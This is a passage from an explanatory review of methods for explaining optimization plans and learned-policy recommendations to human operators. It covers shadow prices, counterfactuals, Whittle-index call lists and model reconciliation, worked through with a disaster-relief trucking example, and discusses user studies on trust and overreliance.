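A conflict set shows that the truck limit matters but not how much. The traditional measure of that is the shadow price, the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. It works well when quantities can vary smoothly. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026), a paper on a software library for analysing finished plans, gives the example of a factory with 100 units of labour and 80 of material. The most profitable plan is to make 40 chairs and 20 tables, which earns 2,200. The shadow price of material is 6.67, so losing 20 units should reduce profit by about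 133, and solving the problem again confirms this. The shadow price is valid as long as the factory has between 50 and 200 units of material.

The number of people reached rises in jumps as trucks are added, because the agency serves each site fully or not at all. Solvers often begin with a linear approximation that allows a site to receive part of its delivery. With 10 trucks, the approximation also serves North and West. An eleventh truck would carry a fifth of East's supplies and reach 48 people, so the shadow price is 48 people per truck. The table compares this figure with the true gains.

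| Trucks | Best plan | People reached | True gain from the last truck | Gain in the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | North + West | 500 | | |
| 11 | North + East | 540 | 40 | 48 |
| 12 | East + West + South | 560 | 20 | 48 |
| 13 | North + West + South | 620 | 60 | 48 |
| 14 | North + East + South | 660 | 40 | 48 |
| 15 | North + East + West | 740 | 80 | 48 |

An agency that bought a twelfth truck because of the shadow price would get less than half the benefit it expected. The best plan also changes abruptly as trucks are added. North loses its delivery with the twelfth truck and gets it back with the thirteenth. East is included with 11 or 12 trucks, dropped with 13 and included again with 14.

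A solver could report any number from 48 to 50, because in the linear approximation an eleventh truck means reaching 48 more people, while losing the tenth means reaching 50 fewer. (The true loss is 60, because the best plan with nine trucks reaches 440.) Fellahi shows the same ambiguity on a standard linear test case, for which three solvers found the same optimal value but reported different shadow prices.

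A shadow price can also draw attention to the wrong limit, as can the common habit of looking for fully used resources. Another of Fellahi's examples assigns five tasks to three production lines at a minimum cost of 43. In the best plan, lines B and C are full and line A is half full. Extra capacity on B or C would save nothing, but one more unit on A would save 2, because A could then take a second task that it does more cheaply. In the linear approximation, line A is also the one worth expanding, but the extra unit is worth only 0.5. Line C still matters because no plan would be feasible if it had one unit less.

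Solvers don't always warn users that shadow prices aren't valid for all-or-nothing problems. When Fellahi requested them for such a problem from six packages, five returned an error or no value, but the solver HiGHS returned 0. An operator could easily take the 0 to mean that another truck would be worthless. Fellahi's library withholds the number and lets the user change or remove a limit and solve the problem again, which shows the true effect of that change.

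Linear problems can be solved again quickly. On a problem with 200 constraints and 160 variables, HiGHS took 1.7 milliseconds per change when it reused earlier work and 16.1 milliseconds when it started afresh. In a test on small whole-number problems, reuse saved almost nothing (86.2 milliseconds against 86.9). Those solves were still fast, but large problems can take minutes or hours each time. For the coordinator, a short table of the true gains from 11, 12 and 13 trucks would be much more useful than a single shadow price.

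### What would have to be different?

The residents of East would probably rather know what would have got them a delivery, which calls for a counterfactual explanation. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, define this using three things: the plans the user would like, the numbers that may change and by how much, and a measure of the size of a change. The system looks for the smallest permitted change that makes one of the desired plans optimal.

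There may be more than one optimal plan after the change, so they distinguish two kinds of counterfactual:

- A **weak** counterfactual makes at least one optimal plan a desired one. If East had 300 people and not 240, East plus West would reach 500, the same as North plus West.
- A **strong** counterfactual makes every optimal plan a desired one. With 301 people in East, East plus West is the only optimal plan.

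The difference matters to the residents because at exactly 300 people, the solver could still return North plus West, so the agency couldn't promise them a delivery. Allowing fractions would complicate strong counterfactuals, because there is no smallest number above 300. Engelhardt and colleagues avoid this problem by using whole numbers.

Earlier work on linear problems also describes a **relative** kind, which requires the desired plan only to score within a chosen factor of the original optimum, not to be optimal itself. East plus West already reaches 88% of the original 500 people. If the agency would accept 90%, East would need only 250 people.

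Changing the truck limit also gives a strong counterfactual, since North plus East is the only optimal plan with 11 trucks. But the agency can't say that East gets a delivery with "at least 11 trucks", because 13 trucks would exclude East again. It also isn't obvious whether a change of one truck is smaller than a change of 60 people. Somebody has to decide how to compare them, and that decision determines which explanation users see.

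### Why counterfactuals are expensive to compute

The system can check a proposed change fairly simply by solving the altered problem twice, once with no added requirement and once with the requirement to serve East. If the two scores are equal, the change is a weak counterfactual. It is a strong one only if the best plan without East also scores lower. At 300 people, the best plans with and without East both reach 500, so the change is only weak. At 301, the best plan with East reaches 501 and the best without it still reaches 500, so the change is strong.

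The search is difficult because there may be an enormous number of changes to check, and each check involves solving planning problems that can themselves be hard. Small changes can also alter the best plan abruptly, as the truck table shows, so the search can't simply follow gradual improvements. Engelhardt and colleagues proved that just deciding whether a counterfactual exists is "Σ₂ᵖ-complete", even when only one constraint can change. Roughly, this means the search would probably remain hard even for a machine that could solve any ordinary planning problem instantly.

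They tested an exact method on problems with 10 to 40 items, in which the solver chooses the cheapest set of items that meets a required total weight. This is nearly a mirror image of the truck problem. The item weights and the required total could each change by up to 5%. Given 10 hours per problem, the method found the smallest change for 668 of 960 problems and reported that no permitted change would work for another 250. It ran out of time on the remaining 42, all with 30 or 40 items.

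Some larger problems are easier. The method found a weak counterfactual for 22 of 44 route-finding problems on networks of 45 to 262 points, in 15 seconds on average.

*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) presents a method that gains speed by giving up the guarantee of finding the smallest change.

1. It generates random changes to the problem and checks which of them are weak counterfactuals.
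2. It uses the results to train a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests. Each test is whether a particular plan would be feasible after the change.
3. It finds the smallest change in each part of the tree that mostly contains counterfactuals.
4. It checks these candidates on the real problem and tries to move them closer to the original numbers.

On problems adapted from Engelhardt and colleagues' tests, the median time fell from 989 seconds with the exact method to 21 with the faster one, and the median size of the change rose by less than 3%. These medians cover the 125 of the 159 problems for which both methods found a counterfactual. The comparison is not perfectly even, because only the faster method could use fractions. The exact method found a counterfactual for 13 problems where the faster one found none, and the reverse happened for two.

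Goerigk and colleagues also tried problems closer to relief planning, with 50 customers and up to 50 possible sites for facilities. They asked 100 questions about what would cause a particular site to open or close, and their method found a counterfactual for 82. Nobody knows how close these are to the smallest possible changes, because no exact method can handle problems of this kind. The method also can't prove that no counterfactual exists, so if it finds none for East, the agency can't tell the residents that nothing would have helped.

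### Can anyone make the change?

A small change on paper may be impossible in practice. The table lists four changes that would each give East a delivery.

| Change | Best plan afterwards | Who could make the change? |
|---|---|---|
| East has 301 people, not 240 | East + West | Nobody, though the count may be wrong |
| North has 239 people, not 300 | East + West | Nobody, though the count may be wrong |
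| East's supplies fit in 4 trucks, not 5 | North + East | The staff who pack the loads |
| The agency has 11 trucks, not 10 | North + East | The agency, if it can hire one |

Each of these changes takes a delivery away from North or West, and an explanation addressed to East might not mention that. Telling residents about the headcount could also tempt them to exaggerate it.

The smallest change that would bring an option into the plan often involves other options. Engelhardt and colleagues give an example in which the best plan left out seven of ten items, and they compute the smallest change that would bring in each one. For five of the seven, that change did not involve the item itself. Similarly, East would have received trucks if fewer people lived in North, which is true but gives East's residents nothing to act on.

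Designers can prevent such answers by limiting which numbers may change. In another example from Engelhardt and colleagues, an authority wants to keep traffic out of a city centre. Lowering the toll on a different road by one unit makes a route around the centre optimal, which is useful advice because the authority controls the tolls. By contrast, Goerigk and colleagues let customer demand in their facility problems double or fall to zero. This helps to test a method but would rarely give a district practical advice.

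Changes that nobody can make may still be useful to the coordinator, because they show how wrong a number must be before the recommendation changes. If families have left North since the count, a comparison with East plus West still seems to support the recommended plan. But a counterfactual shows that the plan is no longer the best if North has fewer than 240 people, so a coordinator who has heard about the departures has a good reason to order a recount before signing. The threshold assumes that the other figures are right. If North and East both have 270 people, the two plans tie even though neither figure has reached its own threshold.

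Neither Engelhardt and colleagues nor Goerigk and colleagues tested their explanations on users. Zehtabi and colleagues tested counterfactuals in the 40-person study described earlier, but those participants imagined being affected by a plan that was optimal and based on correct numbers. We can't infer from their answers whether a threshold of 240 would make a coordinator check the count for North.

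## How can recommendations from a learned policy be explained?

A conflict set names the requirements that rule out a plan, but a learned policy has no list of requirements to draw from. The policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which software takes actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that lead to the most reward in the long run. Many such systems estimate an action value for each option, which is the total reward from taking it now and acting well afterwards, and recommend the option with the highest value. These values come from a network of trained numbers. A designer can still forbid the policy to send an eleventh truck, but nothing inside the policy corresponds to "North takes six trucks and leaves four". A coordinator who asks "Why not East?" can learn that East had a lower value, but this only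 restates the recommendation.

### An adviser that forecasts and then recommends

*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains recommendations from a two-part adviser. In the main example, the adviser guides a taxi driver in a city divided into a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Every ten minutes, a neural network forecasts the number of pick-up requests in each cell from 20 features, such as recent requests, the time and the weather. A learned policy then recommends staying put or moving by up to two cells. Dropping off a passenger earns 10 points, and each ten minutes of driving empty loses 1.

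ADESSE first lists the features that contributed most to the forecast for a cell. It ranks them by Shapley value, which is a feature's average effect on the forecast across all combinations of the other features. The driver can call up this list for the current cell, the recommended one or the next few on the route.

Next comes a heat map, which condenses supply and demand into one index per cell:

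0.75 × (requests ÷ taxis) + 0.25 × (requests ÷ average requests per cell).

If a cell has six forecast requests and three available taxis, and the average cell has two requests, the index is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25. A cell with no taxis gets 0 however many people want one, so it is the same dark red as a cell with no demand, although a driver might consider it the best place to go. The policy uses the forecast requests and the number of taxis, not the index, which the researchers wrote to summarise those two inputs. So the map shows roughly what went into the recommendation but not how the policy weighed it.

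Finally, an arrow in every cell shows what the policy would recommend if the taxi were there. Darker arrows mark cells with greater state importance, defined as

highest action value − lowest action value.

A pale arrow means the choice of action hardly matters. A dark arrow is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the best action is much better than the worst. Suppose the action values are 50, 49 and 10 in one cell and 50, 30 and 28 in another. The first cell has the darker arrow, because the gap between its best and worst actions is 40, compared with 22 in the second. But a driver who takes the second-best action loses only 1 point in the first cell and 20 in the second. Someone deciding whether to overrule the adviser would learn more from the gap between the recommended action and the one they have in mind.

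Schleibaum and colleagues tested the explanations on 28 people, who played the taxi driver in a game. Each person played twelve steps with ADESSE and twelve with a baseline, a set of five maps showing how strongly each input had influenced the advice. Half the players used ADESSE first. The mean time to choose an action was 38.78 with ADESSE and 52.82 with the baseline, presumably in seconds, a significant difference (p = 0.0070). According to the abstract, players also achieved a higher reward with ADESSE, but the difference in means (98.18 against 90.18) missed the study's significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.0796) and could be due to chance.

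Players also gave ADESSE higher ratings on all seven questions about satisfaction, including whether the explanations showed how trustworthy the adviser was. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether ADESSE is better than giving no explanation. People might have decided even faster with the advice alone.

The researchers recorded how often players followed the advice, a direct measure of reliance, but didn't report it. On test data the adviser earned an average of 6.85 points a step, or about 82 over twelve steps, less than the players averaged with either type of explanation. The players may have improved on its advice, or the game may have been easier than the test data.

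### Liking an explanation and understanding it

The ratings would be stronger evidence if people could tell when they had understood an explanation. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 people and the video game Ms. Pacman in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four software players with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life quickly. Participants saw an explanation of a player's behaviour and had to pick its goal from the four. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

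| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but with the sentence they did little better than guessing. When they felt very confident about an answer based on it, they were right only 20.8% of the time. People shown the influence map did no better than chance. ADESSE's baseline also used influence maps, though a different method produced them, so it may have been easy to beat.

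Researchers still rely on ratings. *ReShap* (2026) includes a "trust calibration task" in which people watch pairs of gameplay clips and rate from 1 to 5 how much they trust each player's decisions. These ratings measure stated trust, but measuring calibration would also require comparing them with how reliable the players were.

The policy's goal also matters to a relief coordinator. A policy rewarded for completed deliveries may make the same recommendations for weeks as one rewarded for people reached, then diverge from it when the choice is between many small deliveries and one large one.

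### Asking to see the policy at work

An operator could also look for such days directly. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that answers questions about a learned policy with video clips. The user picks the start and end of a scene from drop-down menus and can add a condition for what happens in between. For example, the user might ask for scenes in which a self-driving car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The system searches a library of recorded runs and plays the matches. A coordinator could ask for simulated weeks in which the road to North was closed. The clips show what the policy did, but the user has to work out why, and the system can't show situations that are missing from the library.

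Forty people without special training tried the system, and the analysis included 38 of them. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six multiple-choice questions about what queries and clips meant. In a second study, thirteen graduate students had to identify what triggered a fault in a car's behavior. The researchers had built the car to drive normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then to try to cause collisions. Eight students could query the system, while the other five watched clips that an algorithm had chosen as important.

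Four of the eight people who asked questions gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five who watched the chosen clips. Four of those five had included the exact trigger among their first guesses, but three of them later switched to an answer that was only partly right. They complained that they couldn't get the clips they needed to test their ideas. The groups are too small for a statistical comparison, but the study is valuable because it included a policy that people should not have trusted. Amitai and colleagues judged that six of the eight who asked questions and four of the five who watched the chosen clips adjusted their confidence sensibly as they investigated. There is therefore no clear evidence that asking questions improved the match between confidence and accuracy.

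### Teams without a shared plan

Clips are harder to follow when several vehicles or crews each have their own policy and act on what they observe nearby. Such a team may have no overall plan to show the operator. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) reconstructs one from records of what each member did.

Suppose crew 1 clears the road and then unloads at North. Crew 2 collects water and then helps crew 1 unload, while crew 3 refuels its truck. The method draws a point for each task in a crew's record, with an arrow to that crew's next task. It merges tasks that crews did together and removes any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary. In the resulting diagram, arrows run from clearing the road and collecting water to unloading at North. Refuelling has no arrows because the records don't establish whether it came before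 or after the other tasks.

The system uses diagrams from many simulated runs to answer three types of question: when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. If the crews always worked as in the example, it would answer "When do crews 1 and 2 unload at North?" by saying that someone must first clear the road and collect the water, and that crew 3 may need to refuel. "May" is accurate here, but an explanation can consist entirely of such possible conditions. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the explanation had 153 possible conditions and no definite ones.

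In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered six questions about which robots did which tasks and in what order. On average, they got 4.25 right with summaries based on the diagrams, significantly more than the 3.1 they got right with a separate flow chart for each robot. They learned their scores before rating the summaries, yet they rated the diagram-based ones significantly higher only for completeness, not for trustworthiness.

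In the second study, 21 people used answers to the three types of question to predict what the robots would do. They made significantly more correct predictions with the new explanations for every type of question, and also rated these explanations as more trustworthy. Both studies compared the new explanations with methods that Boggess and colleagues had adapted from single-robot methods, so there was again no group without explanations. Correct predictions are better evidence of understanding than ratings, but someone can correctly predict that a team will neglect South without noticing that it shouldn't.

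### When half a plan is worse than none

*Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) shows that an operator who doubts a plan and cautiously accepts only part of it can do worse than one who rejects the whole plan, because some actions bring a loss at first and a benefit only if a particular action follows.

Their simplest example can be restated as a two-day relief operation. The agency reaches 100 people a day by its usual route. The policy recommends repairing a bridge on the first day, which leaves time to reach only 50 people, and crossing it on the second day to reach 250. Suppose that in another operation, without a bridge, each recommended change raises that day's total from 100 to 150.

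| What the coordinator accepts | People reached, with the bridge | People reached, without the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 200 | 200 |
| The first change only | 150 | 250 |
| Both changes | 300 | 300 |

The changes are worth the same in total in both operations, but only the second coordinator can safely accept half. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez measure the difference with a strategic link score:

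chance of taking the first action − chance of still taking it if the second were unavailable.

Without a usable crossing, there would be no point in repairing the bridge, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. In the other operation, the first change is worthwhile anyway, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. As with a contrastive explanation, the system adds a requirement and plans again. To do this, it needs access to the planning process or a good model of it. Replanning with a large learned policy could require retraining the policy.

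The researchers tested three ways of presenting recommendations in 100 randomly generated problems where shortcuts opened only after certain preparations. When simulated users could pick freely, the worst selections tended to leave them worse off than before. Requiring users to accept every recommendation or none prevented this but brought large gains only to those willing to make many changes. Grouping the linked recommendations also prevented it, and helped users who wanted to change little as well. No people took part, so it is unknown whether operators would respect the groups. The score also misses some links. If the repaired bridge leads to two equally good routes, the repair stays worthwhile when either one is closed, so the score doesn't detect that the repair is linked to both.

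### A priority score for each patient

Health programmes often face the simpler choice of whom to contact this week. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers can phone only a few of them. From April 2022, a system called SAHELI helped decide whom to call, as Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment*. SAHELI uses an index policy, which scores each person by the value of intervening now and selects those with the highest scores.

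SAHELI counts a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A model uses details such as her age, income and education to estimate how likely she is to be engaged the following week with and without a call. The system then computes a score called the Whittle index, which is the hypothetical bonus for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally attractive to the planner.

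The table gives three invented cases and, for simplicity, looks only one week ahead. The bonus then equals the difference that a call makes.

| Mother | Chance of engagement without a call | Chance with a call | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 0.05 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 0.40 |
| C | 75% | 85% | 0.10 |

With one call available, the health worker phones B, because the score indicates that a call to B should do more good than a call to A or C. The score doesn't measure the risk that someone will stop listening, which is highest for A, or the danger to their health. A worker who reads it as a risk score will wonder why A ranks last.

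The actual index also counts the effect on later weeks. *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* (2023) shows why this matters in a programme that asked patients to verify each day that they were following their treatment. A policy that accounted only for the next day tended to pick patients who were likely to verify anyway, and it did worse overall than one that accounted for long-term effects. The paper also lists the five features that best predict the long-term score. For example, the score is higher for older patients. Such a list could help staff recognise general patterns, but it wouldn't fully explain one patient's rank.

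The trials suggest that SAHELI's scores direct calls well. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, published in 2022, the index reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with no calls. Calling mothers in rotation reduced it by only 5%, although the difference between the two methods was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.098). These figures measure whether mothers kept listening rather than trust in the system. Each week's list goes automatically to an app that health workers use. The trials didn't test whether the workers understood the scores or would have noticed a bad list.

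### What the score hides

A single number can't show how much evidence supports it. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities*, note that ARMMAN can call only about 2% of mothers each week, so at any time many or most have never received a call. Estimates of how these mothers would respond to a call have to come from other people's data. Two mothers could both score 0.40, one after several calls and the other after none.

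The probabilities behind the score may also be inaccurate. SAHELI's developers later trained its model to produce good call lists instead of the most accurate forecasts. In a trial with three groups of 3,000 mothers, this version reduced the loss of engagement by 31%, compared with 10% for the version trained for accuracy. Verma and colleagues conclude that a slightly inaccurate model is preferable if it leads to better decisions. That is sensible for choosing whom to call, but if a worker is told that a mother has a 20% chance of listening, that figure may be wrong even though the system ranks mothers well.

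The score also reflects a judgement about whose engagement matters. SAHELI's reward is 1 for each engaged mother and 0 for each mother who isn't engaged. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) points out that health models with only two states can't represent degrees of illness. In *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) interviewed ARMMAN staff and learned that the system gave similar priority to mothers with very different risks of complications. Staff considered this wrong because lower-risk mothers often have other support.

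Jain and colleagues propose letting health experts state goals for whole groups, such as moving calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers. Their method alters past call records to match the goal, then searches for rewards that would lead an index policy to make the choices in the altered records. This could produce a better ranking, but a worker who sees only the new score still won't know which goal it reflects.

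Finally, the index scores each person separately, so it can miss how today's calls affect later options. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (Ghosh, Nagaraj et al., 2022) gives an example with two equally large groups and enough weekly calls for one of them. Patients in the first group engage for one week after a call, then drop out regardless of further calls. Patients in the second stay engaged as long as they are called every week, but drop out permanently if they miss one call. An engaged week is worth 1 in the first group and slightly less in the second, so the index favours the first. A week later, both groups have dropped out or are about to, and further calls have no effect.

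If an engaged week in the second group is worth 0.9 and each week counts 90% as much as the one before, the best policy's total reward is at least nine times the index policy's. The example is deliberately extreme, and ARMMAN's mothers can start listening again. But a health worker who knows that a patient needs regular calls has good reason to question a low score, and the problem can't be seen from the score alone.

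## What if the user and the system see the situation differently?

A health worker may know something about a patient that isn't in the system's data. Users can also lack information that the system has. For example, a good plan can look wrong to a coordinator who hasn't heard that rubble is blocking a road. Telling the coordinator that the plan is optimal won't resolve the disagreement, because another plan would be better if the road were clear. A useful explanation has to supply the missing facts.

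Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested a method called model reconciliation, which compares the system's model of the situation with the user's. A model here covers the facts, the goals and what each action does. The method looks for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that would make the recommended plan optimal in that model too.

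### The smallest correction that is enough

Suppose the system has four correct facts that the coordinator lacks:

1. Rubble blocks the short road to East. Because of the detour, East needs five trucks, not four.
2. Truck 11 is back from repair.
3. Truck 7 has broken down.
4. South has 120 people, not 100.

The coordinator's count of 10 working trucks is still correct, but only because the second and third facts cancel out. If East needed four trucks, North plus East would take all 10 and reach 540 people, so North plus West, which reaches 500, looks like a mistake to the coordinator.

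Let U be the user's picture, E a set of corrections and U + E the picture after the user accepts them. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if the recommended plan is then optimal:

value of the recommended plan in U + E = value of the best plan in U + E.

In the truck example, the value is the number of people reached. (The researchers worked with costs, where lower is better.) A minimally complete explanation is the smallest E that satisfies this equation. Here it contains only the news about the road. Once East needs five trucks, North plus East needs 11 and is no longer feasible, so North plus West becomes the best plan. None of the other three facts would be enough alone.

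Listing all four differences would also satisfy the equation, but on a large operation it could overwhelm the coordinator. Another option is to correct only the facts that concern actions in the plan. The coordinator would learn that truck 11 is replacing truck 7 and see that the agency can carry out the plan. But the explanation would leave out the blocked road, because no truck in the plan uses it, so the coordinator would still prefer East.

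A minimal explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. The table shows an example in which a coordinator hears the facts one at a time.

| Facts the coordinator has heard | Working trucks, in the coordinator's picture | Trucks East needs | Best plan in that picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | North + East (540) |
| Blocked road | 10 | 5 | North + West (500) |
| Blocked road, truck 11 repaired | 11 | 5 | North + East (540) |
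| Blocked road, truck 11 repaired, truck 7 broken | 10 | 5 | North + West (500) |

The news that the truck has been repaired is true, but it makes the recommended plan look wrong again. A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this by giving the smallest set of corrections after which the plan stays optimal, no matter which other facts from its model the system reveals later. In this case it contains the first three facts and leaves out South's headcount, which makes no difference.

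The longer explanation suits a coordinator who will question many plans over several days, because a shorter answer about one plan can undermine an earlier answer about another. Its guarantee covers only what is already in the system's model. For example, if the road to North closes tomorrow, North plus West will no longer be optimal, whatever explanation the coordinator received today.

The system could also avoid the disagreement by recommending the plan the user expects. Researchers call such a plan explicable. It needs no explanation, but it may be expensive or impossible, as North plus East is.

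### Commanders, robots and outdated maps

Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies based on a mock search-and-rescue operation. A robot works inside a damaged building while a human commander, whose map predates the disaster, directs it from outside. Rubble has since closed some paths, and others have opened.

The first study examined what kind of explanation people would give. Participants played the robot's role and marked corrections on a teammate's faulty map to show that their plan would work and was the best one. Each explained 12 plans. The 12 people who received only this instruction mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10 also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

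People can produce minimal explanations, but they didn't choose them unprompted. The researchers suggest this was because the maps had few differences and nobody was short of time, so a full list was easy to give. Participants agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some compared the cost of the plan with the cost of an alternative. This suggests that a correction and a contrastive explanation work best together, so that the coordinator learns both that rubble blocks the road and how that affects the plan with East.

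In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a plan on their own map and had to decide whether it was the best plan or merely one that worked, or pass. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Points counted towards a bonus of up to $10. Those who asked received all the differences, a minimal explanation, or one limited to the actions in the plan.

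Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. They also generally recognised when an explanation showed only that the plan would work, not that it was the best. These were real decisions with money at stake, so they are better evidence than ratings of understanding. But no group had to judge the same plans without access to explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations improved those decisions.

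Sometimes the robot proposed the plan the commander would expect, or a compromise between that plan and its own best one. The researchers' averages show what the robot gave up by doing so.

| Plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the robot's map | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the commander's map | 16 | 0 |

The compromise shortened the explanation, but commanders asked for one about as often as they did with the robot's best plan, since both plans looked wrong on their map. They asked much less often about plans that matched their map, though still about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged caution because participants had heard that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, although none of the plans was impossible.

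In a questionnaire at the end, a majority of participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. They were reporting this from memory, and their trust could have grown because of the explanations or because the robot kept being right. Measuring trust repeatedly would give a clearer record, and *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) describes a plan to do this with a short questionnaire after each round of robot errands. Even then, the robot would have to be wrong sometimes for anyone to tell whether trust followed its reliability.

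### What is happening, what it means and what comes next

Model reconciliation starts from one plan and corrects only what bears on it, whereas explanations based on situation awareness aim for a broader understanding. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army, applied the idea to what an automated agent should show its operator. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) matches a type of explanation to each of these three levels. The table adds examples for the relief trucks.

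| Level | What the explanation covers | Relief example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The current state of the world | Rubble blocks the short road to East. |
| Comprehension | The system's current decision | East now needs five trucks, so it no longer fits alongside North. |
| Projection | What the system will do next | If the road reopens before loading starts, the recommendation will change to North plus East. |

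The projection is particularly useful to someone who has to approve the plan, because it shows which news should prompt a second look.

Researchers often measure situation awareness by interrupting the task and asking questions with checkable answers. This avoids relying on people's own sense of how well they understand, but the interruptions can add stress and harm performance. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence science organisation, found that some transparency seemed to improve operators' performance but too much could reduce it. Findings differed across the studies it covered on how much information to show and what kind.

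DST Group also funded research on explanations for military commanders. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*, a short summary of that work, describes experiments in which people allocated resources with help from an AI planning agent. The explanations drew on theories of how people understand complex situations. People who received them performed better and trusted the agent more than people who received none. The summary doesn't include figures, identify a paper, or mention whether the agent ever gave bad advice, so it's unclear whether the added trust was deserved.

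Tim Miller, who led the research, is an author of two published papers that nearly fit this description. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) used a simulation with several vehicles to compare two ways of delivering an explanation. Some operators had to step through it in a fixed order, while others could request the parts they wanted. Requesting information led to more trust in the system, and performance stayed the same or improved. When a coordinator has a convoy waiting, this supports showing the blocked road first and the rest on request.

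The other paper is less encouraging. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a simulated radiology task and in a version of Coloured Trails, a game in which players spend coloured chips to cross a board. The explanations shortened the tasks and often made decisions more accurate, but they did not reduce errors from relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them.

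Accuracy and overreliance can rise together when a system is usually right. In the earlier example, eight of the ten plans are sound. A coordinator who approves six of the sound plans and one of the bad ones makes seven correct decisions. If explanations then lead the coordinator to approve all ten, eight decisions are correct, but both bad plans go ahead. The Melbourne summary reports better performance and greater trust, which is compatible with this outcome.

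### More context about a landing

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes an experiment that gave people the information behind an AI's recommendation without explaining the algorithm. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars who had to approve or abort a probe's landing. All of them saw six charts of the proposed trajectory, showing measures such as speed and heating. Two-thirds also saw the conditions for the landing: the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Everyone made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

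In the first phase, 90 people made 10 decisions each with an AI that was always right. Without the context, people's initial decisions matched the AI's about 60% to 85% of the time. With it, they matched 80% to 95% of the time, a significant improvement (p = 0.0001). But the context didn't improve the final result, since every group agreed with the AI about 90% of the time after seeing its recommendation.

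*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, the same team's 2022 report on this phase, describes people without context as over-relying on the AI because they changed their answers to match it more often. But every such change corrected a wrong answer, so none of them was overreliance.

The second phase could show overreliance because the AI was right only 60% of the time. It failed in particular weather conditions, which another 90 people had to discover for themselves. Context significantly reduced their final agreement with its wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006), but even with the most context, people still followed wrong advice roughly 40% of the time.

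In a study by Srivastava and colleagues, context improved people's reliance on the AI, but people with context also reported more effort and mental demand. The researchers conclude that context calibrated trust, but their questionnaire doesn't support this, because ratings of the AI's capabilities did not differ significantly with the amount of context (p = 0.48).

Some participants had to label each trajectory chart "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe", but this extra work didn't significantly reduce agreement with wrong advice. Making people examine the proposal more closely apparently helped less than showing them the conditions it had to suit.

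The benefit may have come partly from the AI's correct assessment of the conditions and not only from the satellite, storm and entry data. People who saw the conditions also learned whether the AI rated them safe or risky, and that rating was always correct, even in the second phase. Someone who had just learned that conditions were risky had an obvious reason to doubt a recommendation to land. The study also had no group that received an explanation of the algorithm, so it can't show that context works better than such an explanation.

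### When the user is right

Model reconciliation treats every difference between the two models as a gap in the user's knowledge. In the search-and-rescue studies this was true by design, because the robot had a current map and the commander had an old one. The Mars study also didn't test cases where the user knows something the system doesn't. Its AI sometimes made bad recommendations, but it always assessed the conditions correctly, and participants had no additional information about them.

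A relief coordinator may well have newer information than the system. Suppose a driver phones to say that the short road to East is open again. North plus East now needs only 10 trucks and would reach 540 people. The system still lists the road as blocked, so it recommends North plus West and gives the same explanation as before. If the coordinator accepts that explanation, 40 fewer people get supplies. The method has worked as designed, finding the smallest correction to the coordinator's picture of the situation that makes the recommended plan optimal, but that correction is false.

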